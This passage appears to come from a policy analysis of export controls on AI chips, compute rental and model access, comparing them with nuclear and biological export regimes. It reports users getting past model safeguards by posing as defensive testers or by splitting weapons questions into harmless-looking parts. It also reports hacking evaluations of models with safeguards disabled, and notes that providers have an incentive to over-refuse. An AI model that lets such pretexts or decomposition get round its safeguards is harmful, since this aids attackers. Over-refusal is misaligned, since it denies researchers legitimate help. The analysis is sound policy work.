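The withdrawal had conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. He did not set out criteria for doing so or give Anthropic a right to notice or appeal.

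The directive also gave other developers reason to pay attention. Ten days earlier, the president had issued an executive order allowing companies to voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would happen if a company did not volunteer, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

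### Rented computing power

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns chips and their use through data centres. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them in a third country, much as a weapons programme orders through a front company. Unlike goods bought through a front company, the chips never left the data centre, and earlier BIS guidance had treated computing services as outside its rules.

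Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5, which includes China). BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's power. That is roughly 750 H100 chips, which is few for a company training an advanced model but far more than most businesses need.

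Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and National Law Review (2026) describe several provisions that make evasion harder:

- An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres, because their capacity counts together.
- The rule covers indirect access, for example when a customer from another country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.
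- A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide it, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and may not simply proceed.
- A data centre that already has the chips needs authorisation if it later starts renting them out in this way.

Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the supplier files a report. Data centres already serving these companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

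This is a destination-based control that treats the customer's headquarters as the destination. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counts as Chinese, while a German company's office in Shanghai does not. The list also depends on arms embargoes that the United States imposes for many reasons unrelated to computing. A Cambodian company would have fallen under the rule if BIS had not removed Cambodia from Group D:5 in February 2026.

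In its announcement of the rule, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) links this wording to a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The firm also questions the rule's legal basis, because BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act on the apparent premise that it needed new powers from Congress. The government has a better argument than it had in June, because the rule attaches conditions to the supply and later use of chips and servers, which are goods that BIS plainly controls.

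### Five countries and the Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS judged that chips sent there were at unacceptable risk of diversion to places such as China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Officials review applications case by case, considering American national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

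The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if they have different owners.

| Buyer of advanced AI servers | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| American-owned data centre in Malaysia, with local customers | No, if the exporter files the reports |
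| American-owned data centre in Malaysia, renting above the threshold to Chinese companies | Yes |
| German-owned data centre in Germany, with local customers | No |
| German-owned data centre in Germany, renting above the threshold to Chinese companies | Yes |

BIS may have good reason to trust American owners more, since it can inspect and punish them more easily. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets. Four of the five countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement and the fifth, Brazil, is an observer, so the rule fits unusually well with the Movement's old complaint about undue restrictions on developing countries.

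Lawyers' summaries differ on the Emirates. Holland & Knight lists it as a sixth country with a new licence requirement, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster, National Law Review and A&O Shearman name only the other five. BIS's July announcement suggests that a requirement already existed, because there would have been little point in approving particular recipients if nobody in the Emirates needed a licence. The November rule may therefore keep that requirement for everyone else in the country rather than create a new one. Either way, the Emirati government and the approved companies seem to have kept their licence-free access.

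The rule also favours some countries' chip designers. Factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two favoured Country Groups cannot qualify as authorised, which excludes Israeli companies even though Israel is a close American partner.

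BIS will accept comments on the whole rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### Companies' own restrictions

AI companies also decide which countries to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and neither list has included China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests to its models from software in unsupported countries. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore lost access while a Singaporean-owned firm there kept it, much as under the government's later rule on data centres. These restrictions are terms of service, so a company can change them without public consultation, and a customer it turns away cannot apply for a licence.

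### Responses from other governments

Some governments objected to the Diffusion Rule as soon as it appeared. In January 2025, the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on chip sales to selected EU members, and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, but it had its own objections, so the allies' protests do not fully explain the decision.

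Malaysia responded in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. The ministry relied on the catch-all provision in Malaysia's 2010 export control law because the chips were not yet on the country's control list. Malaysia was still included in the list of five countries in November 2026. The permit requirement may nevertheless help Malaysian buyers, since American officials consider a country's export controls when they review an application.

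Reactions to the June directive are harder to judge. Five American senators warned in a letter that allies might turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without notice (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). As evidence, they wrote that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise reflects investors' expectations and does not show that any allied government changed suppliers. The warning is still plausible, because a foreign hospital or ministry that built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for 18 days through no fault of its own.

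Governments at the United Nations have agreed more easily on sharing AI than on export controls. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries had co-sponsored it. China's resolutions on peaceful uses have divided the Assembly much more. The latest passed two weeks after the new chip rule took effect, but the First Committee had approved it before BIS issued the rule, so it was not a reply to the rule.

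## Which parts of the controls carry over to AI models

When a company in an Australia Group country sells a fermenter abroad, its government knows what the item is, who is buying it and what the buyer has promised. The government may also have evidence about the recipient state from an outside verifier, and other members have agreed to consult it before approving a sale like one it has refused. Most of these have a rough counterpart for AI models, but there is no outside verifier, and the provider often does not know who the recipient is.

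| Part of the control | Fermenter or reactor part | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | A machine, a material or a document | The weights, a single answer, or continuing access |
| Licensing decision | An official reviews one sale | An official could approve a customer, but only software can check every answer |
| Recipient | A named buyer at an address | An account whose owner may hide a name, country or sponsor |
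| End-use assurance | A statement by the buyer or its government | Terms of service, or a government's promise |
| Outside verifier | The IAEA for nuclear items, the OPCW for some chemicals, nobody for biological items | Nobody |
| Coordinated suppliers | The NSG and the AG | No equivalent group |

### Weights, answers and access

A copy of a model's weights is the closest match to a fermenter. The recipient can run it without the supplier's help, alter it and pass it on, and the supplier can't take it back. But the existing control lists define software and technology by their connection to a listed item. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance, and unlisted software must be "specially designed or modified" for the item. A general-purpose model that can discuss centrifuges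 among many other subjects would not easily meet either test, but a small model trained on carefully selected data to improve centrifuge rotors might. The two groups' lists could therefore cover some narrow models, while general ones would be left to the catch-all controls.

A government could instead treat each answer as the controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already covers some answers, because its definitions include information needed to make or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what produced that information. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, worked with an expert on military export rules to test models from four leading American developers. Using plain questions and no jailbreaks, they got every model to produce information that would probably count as controlled technical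 data in at least one category of military equipment. They did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the test shows a legal problem but not how much the answers would help a weapons maker.

A provider could argue in its defence that its model repeats published information, which the rules exempt. Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. The defence will still cover many answers, but identifying them would require searching the literature and comparing it with what the model said.

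Access, which the Commerce Department chose as the controlled item in June 2026, has the weakest legal footing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes recover source code from it.

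The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, training another model on a very large number of its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this would work, since object code doesn't count as a release merely because someone could reverse engineer it. The comparison with object code is a little unfair to the department, because Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories used distillation to extract abilities from its models. But that would justify action against the accounts doing it, not a ban on every foreign user.

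The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating a model's answers as the technology. The user plainly receives an answer, so nobody would need to argue about whether there was a release. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he called the legal authority for the June directive plausible, though the facts were unclear. But the directive does not fit his suggestion well, because it named two models and no particular answers, and Mayer Brown noted that it did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make.

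A government that wants to license AI use has a good legal claim over some of a model's answers, but a popular model gives far too many for officials to review. Licensing access to the model would be much easier, but the US government would probably need new legislation to secure its authority to do so.

### Licensing a customer

An expert may need hours, according to Just Security, to decide whether one piece of technical information is controlled, but an AI model answers a user in seconds. The decision also depends on who receives the information and where. The same information might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, count as a deemed export if a South African received it in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

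Officials could realistically license the customer instead. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that BIS can already issue a multi-year authorisation covering repeated transfers to named foreign parties. A vaccine institute could apply for its staff to use a model with fewer safeguards for a described project, much as chipmakers in China obtained validated end-user status for hydrogen fluoride. This would work for a few thousand laboratories, but not for the general public.

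Companies that test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge already face export licensing rules that depend on the recipient's country. A test can produce unpublished instructions for making a pathogen or toxin, and showing them to a foreign colleague may be a deemed export. For some of this technology, BIS requires no licence if the colleague comes from an Australia Group member. A British tester could therefore read a result that a Singaporean tester would need a licence to read. Information about militarised biological agents falls under stricter State Department rules, which require authorisation even for close allies.

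Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first licence can take a month or more, while companies want to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, test with Americans only, or risk breaking the law. OpenAI complained about this to the White House in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation. Controls meant to keep weapons knowledge from foreigners may therefore leave American models less thoroughly tested. But the controls also give companies a reason to test before release, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, because a company might be liable for exporting a dangerous answer.

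### No inspectorate for AI use

The NSG can make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale because the IAEA carries out the inspections. No international body certifies how a state uses AI, so no supplier could set an equivalent condition.

Creating such a body would be harder than copying the IAEA. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the amount with a country's records, but a model can help with both a vaccine and a weapon without using up anything an inspector could count. R Street, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials follow goods by their serial numbers. This is a fair objection to controls on weights that a recipient has already copied, but it is too pessimistic about models that stay on their provider's servers, where the provider can cut off a customer.

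Inspectors could count chips more easily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to restrict AI development, considers chip monitoring feasible largely because few manufacturers can make advanced chips. It adds that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. Chip inspections might reveal that a state was training a large model, but they would not show what its scientists had asked an existing one.

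Without inspectors, a supplier would have to judge each recipient state much as the Australia Group's members do, by its capabilities, its past conduct and the available intelligence. Governments would disagree about these judgments, and a refused state would have no inspection report to use in its defense. Audits, hosting agreements and government assurances could each supply some of the missing evidence.

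**Audits.** A laboratory could keep records of its staff's use of a model and let outsiders examine them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar for organisations that test AI models: screened staff, security rules, records that the government can review and periodic audits. This could work well for an institute that wants to show it is behaving properly, but an audit of that institute would not reveal a second laboratory using other accounts. Iraq hid its bomb programme from nuclear inspectors in much the same way.

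Under a hosting agreement, a supplier could run the model on servers it controls and give a foreign government access on agreed terms. This resembles the NSG's rule that enrichment plants should be delivered as black boxes, so that the recipient cannot copy the technology. The supplier could keep records and stop the service if it found a weapons project. The government would then lose the model at once, though not the answers it had already received. India, by contrast, kept its Canadian reactor after its 1974 nuclear test.

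The recipient may not want to depend this much on the supplier, or to let a foreign company see the questions its security services ask. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises states without leading AI companies to run licensed or freely downloadable models on infrastructure they control for sensitive government work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would protect the recipient from being cut off, but it would also prevent the supplier from seeing how the recipient used the model. A neutral body might hold the usage records for both sides, but they would first have to agree on which body to use.

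BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power is a partial model for such agreements. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks and to warn the data centre about restricted uses. But these checks concern who rents the chips, so a supplier could satisfy them without learning whether a customer was designing weapons.

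**Government assurances.** Promises are the easiest of the three to arrange, and states will make them in return for access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as part of their AI partnership with the United States. An assurance of peaceful use would give a supplier clear grounds to end access after a breach, but someone has to discover the breach. The IAEA does this for most promises made to NSG suppliers. A promise about AI would be closer to BWC membership, which no inspectorate checks.

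Recipients also need assurance that suppliers will not cut them off, because a state that expects to lose access eventually has less reason to accept suppliers' audits. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis. European countries that had been its allies for decades still built their own system, Galileo.

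### What a provider can know about a user

A company exporting a fermenter knows who ordered it but has to guess how the buyer will use it. An AI provider can often read exactly what a user asks for, but may know the user only by an email address and a means of payment.

CSET argues that it is already difficult to use American AI models to help another country develop weapons, because the American catch-all has a broad test of knowledge and another rule bans Americans from supporting weapons work. The ban on support is especially useful because it covers services. An American company that knowingly lets a foreign biological weapons programme use its model probably breaks the law, whether or not the model's answers count as exports. The dispute over access therefore matters most when the provider doesn't know whom it is helping.

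Suppose a user says she works for a defence ministry and asks how to make a toxin more stable in the air. The provider has good reason to suspect a weapons use and some idea of the sponsor. If another user asks why a vacuum pump is losing pressure, the provider learns nothing about either, even if the pump is in a secret enrichment plant.

A harder case is a user who, over several months, asks hundreds of ordinary engineering questions that together describe a centrifuge plant. The provider has the evidence on its servers, but no employee has connected the questions. The provider might count as knowing if it deliberately avoided looking, but this is less clear if it just failed to make the connection. BIS could settle this by stating what checks it expects, as it has for data centres.

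Users can also lie about their purpose. In a hacking campaign detected in September 2025, operators got Anthropic's coding model to help by presenting the work as defensive security testing. They used it against about thirty organisations, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic later attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, although the company did not offer its models in China. The case suggests that a provider can sometimes identify a state sponsor by investigating a long pattern of use, though Anthropic was much less able to do so when the first requests arrived.

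A provider may be liable if its model gives out controlled technical information, even if the provider doesn't know it has. According to Just Security, the company that runs a closed model is the exporter of its answers. Civil penalties for export violations do not require fault, so a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. This gives the provider an incentive to refuse too many requests, like an exporter who turns away every buyer from an unfamiliar country.

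### Screening 100 million users

Suppose a model has 100 million users and 1,000 of them work for a weapons programme in a barred state. The provider screens every user once, detecting 90 per cent of the barred users and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, and real rates for recognising a user's hidden state sponsor do not seem to be public. Anthropic's success rate for its new filter is for recognising jailbreaks, which is a different task.

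The system would correctly flag 900 people and miss 100. It would also flag about 100,000 innocent users, because 0.1 per cent of nearly 100 million is still a large number. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the starting case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
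| Detection improves to 99% | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Barred users learn to hide, and detection falls to 30% | 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Only 100 users are barred | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| The provider screens only 1 million users of advanced scientific features, including all 1,000 barred users | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

Reducing false alarms changes the proportion a great deal, as does screening a smaller group in which barred users are more common. Better detection hardly changes it. The last row depends on a generous assumption, though, because a weapons programme also needs help with ordinary programming and engineering.

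Screening every conversation would produce more false alarms than screening each user once. If an innocent user had 100 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the provider would have about a 10 per cent chance of flagging that user at least once. Across the whole service, it would wrongly flag more than nine million people. In practice, the same users would probably set off the system repeatedly, so the number would be lower.

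A flag that is right less than 1 per cent of the time does not show a "high probability" of weapons work, so it would not by itself give the provider knowledge under the catch-all. It is more like a red flag, which an exporter should resolve before shipping. Reviewing the roughly 101,000 flags in the starting case, at one hour each, would take about 60 full-time staff a year, which a large AI company could afford.

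If these reviewers confirmed 80 per cent of the correct flags and wrongly upheld 2 per cent of the incorrect ones, they would exclude 720 barred users and 2,000 innocent ones. That is far better than acting on every flag, but it assumes the reviewers can find out something the software could not, such as who employs the user. If they only reread the same prompts, they may repeat the software's mistakes.

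Case-by-case licensing avoids much of this problem because the applicant has to provide the missing information. If 10,000 laboratories applied for weapons-relevant help and each application took five hours, about 30 officials could handle them in a year. If ten applicants worked for barred programmes, and officials caught nine and wrongly refused 1 per cent of the rest, about 100 innocent laboratories would lose access. Officials could tell each one why or ask for more documents. Licensing all 100 million users this way would require nearly 300,000 officials.

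But licensing moves some of the harm to people who never apply. A small university laboratory without a compliance office may decide that applying is not worth the trouble, just as it may give up on buying a listed fermenter. A weapons programme can also avoid the licensing officials by using an ordinary account, so the provider would still have to restrict what unlicensed users can get from the model.

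### Refusing some states or refusing everyone

A provider could refuse the same weapons help to everyone, without working out which state a user belongs to. It would not have to turn away whole countries, as the June directive did. Iranian and American students could both ask about cell biology, and neither could get instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

Uniform refusal is easier to enforce because the provider judges only the request and doesn't need passports, company ownership records or intelligence about foreign laboratories. A front company gains nothing by moving from a barred country to a trusted one. The rule is also consistent with the BWC and the CWC, and it gives the Non-Aligned Movement much less reason to complain of discrimination.

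Users can still evade a model's refusals by dividing a weapons problem into harmless-looking questions or using a jailbreak. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past safety defences more than 70 per cent of the time. The provider also has to keep its refusals narrow, because American export rules cover so much aerospace, manufacturing and electronics that refusing everything on them would severely limit a model's use in ordinary research and teaching. Even a narrow rule would obstruct some scientists who work on vaccines, detectors or treatments for nerve agent poisoning, because their questions can resemble a weapons maker's.

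The best case for an AI restriction that varies by state rests on that legitimate work. A government laboratory preparing for an attack may need to know how an attacker would proceed. The need is clearest in cyber security, where the person repairing a system often has to find the same weakness as the person breaking into it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Refusing this help to everyone would leave a well-defended ally no better off than a hostile state, and would harm the ally more if the hostile state had another source.

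Suppliers that select by recipient can also respond to a state's conduct. A supplier could restrict a state that had used chemical weapons and later restore its access, which gives that state a reason to change that a uniform rule would not. For nuclear weapons, treating recipients differently also has some legal basis in the NPT.

These advantages depend on the provider identifying the right people, which the screening example shows is difficult. If the software treats a user's language, location or nationality as a sign of risk, most of the people it wrongly flags will have ties to barred states. A chemist who left Iran twenty years ago might lose access in Toronto, while a weapons engineer rents an account in a trusted country. Selection therefore burdens legitimate researchers from some countries more than others, without reliably stopping the weapons programmes it targets.

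Uniform refusal seems the better rule for biological and chemical weapons when a model is open to the public. Providers can apply it with the information they have, and no state has a lawful claim to the offensive help they would withhold. The case for it is weaker in cyber security, where refusing to help with attack techniques also deprives many defenders of ordinary tools.

Laboratories with a good reason for access would still need exceptions, and these can easily end up depending on the laboratory's country again. For example, the safe harbour proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues might admit foreigners only from "specified low-risk jurisdictions". A country list does less harm here because it affects only applicants for sensitive help, not every user of the model. But an excellent laboratory in an unlisted country would still be denied access unless officials judged it on its own record.

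### Rival suppliers and downloadable models

Refusals of either kind work only if the user can't get the same help elsewhere. AI suppliers should be easier to coordinate than fermenter makers in one respect, because the leading ones are in fewer countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all fifty top-ranked foundation models came from the United States or China. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they helped to found the NSG, but they shared an interest in preventing new nuclear powers. American and Chinese AI companies compete for the same customers, and no agreement commits them to consult one another about the users they refuse.

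The no-undercut rule would be hard to copy for AI, because a refused user can open an account under another name and rephrase the question. The existing groups would also be slow to help. Allen and Goldston consider the multilateral system too slow and inflexible for the targeted controls the United States has placed on China.

The day after the June directive barred Anthropic from serving foreigners, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). They also report that Chinese downloadable models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of AI users, but the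 rise shows that many people are willing to switch.

Downloadable models still trailed the best closed ones at hacking in the latest joint government test, published on 23 July 2026. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
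| Gained full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The gap is large, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test covered only hacking, so it doesn't show how far downloadable models trail closed ones in biology, chemistry or nuclear engineering.

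Under an agreement, suppliers could withhold only the help that closed models give beyond what a state can get from downloadable models or build for itself, as India did with reactors. That advantage may not last long at any given level of ability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level about every eight months. They also advise states to keep copies of lawfully obtained downloadable models and the computers to run them. A state that does this will keep those models' abilities whatever suppliers later agree.
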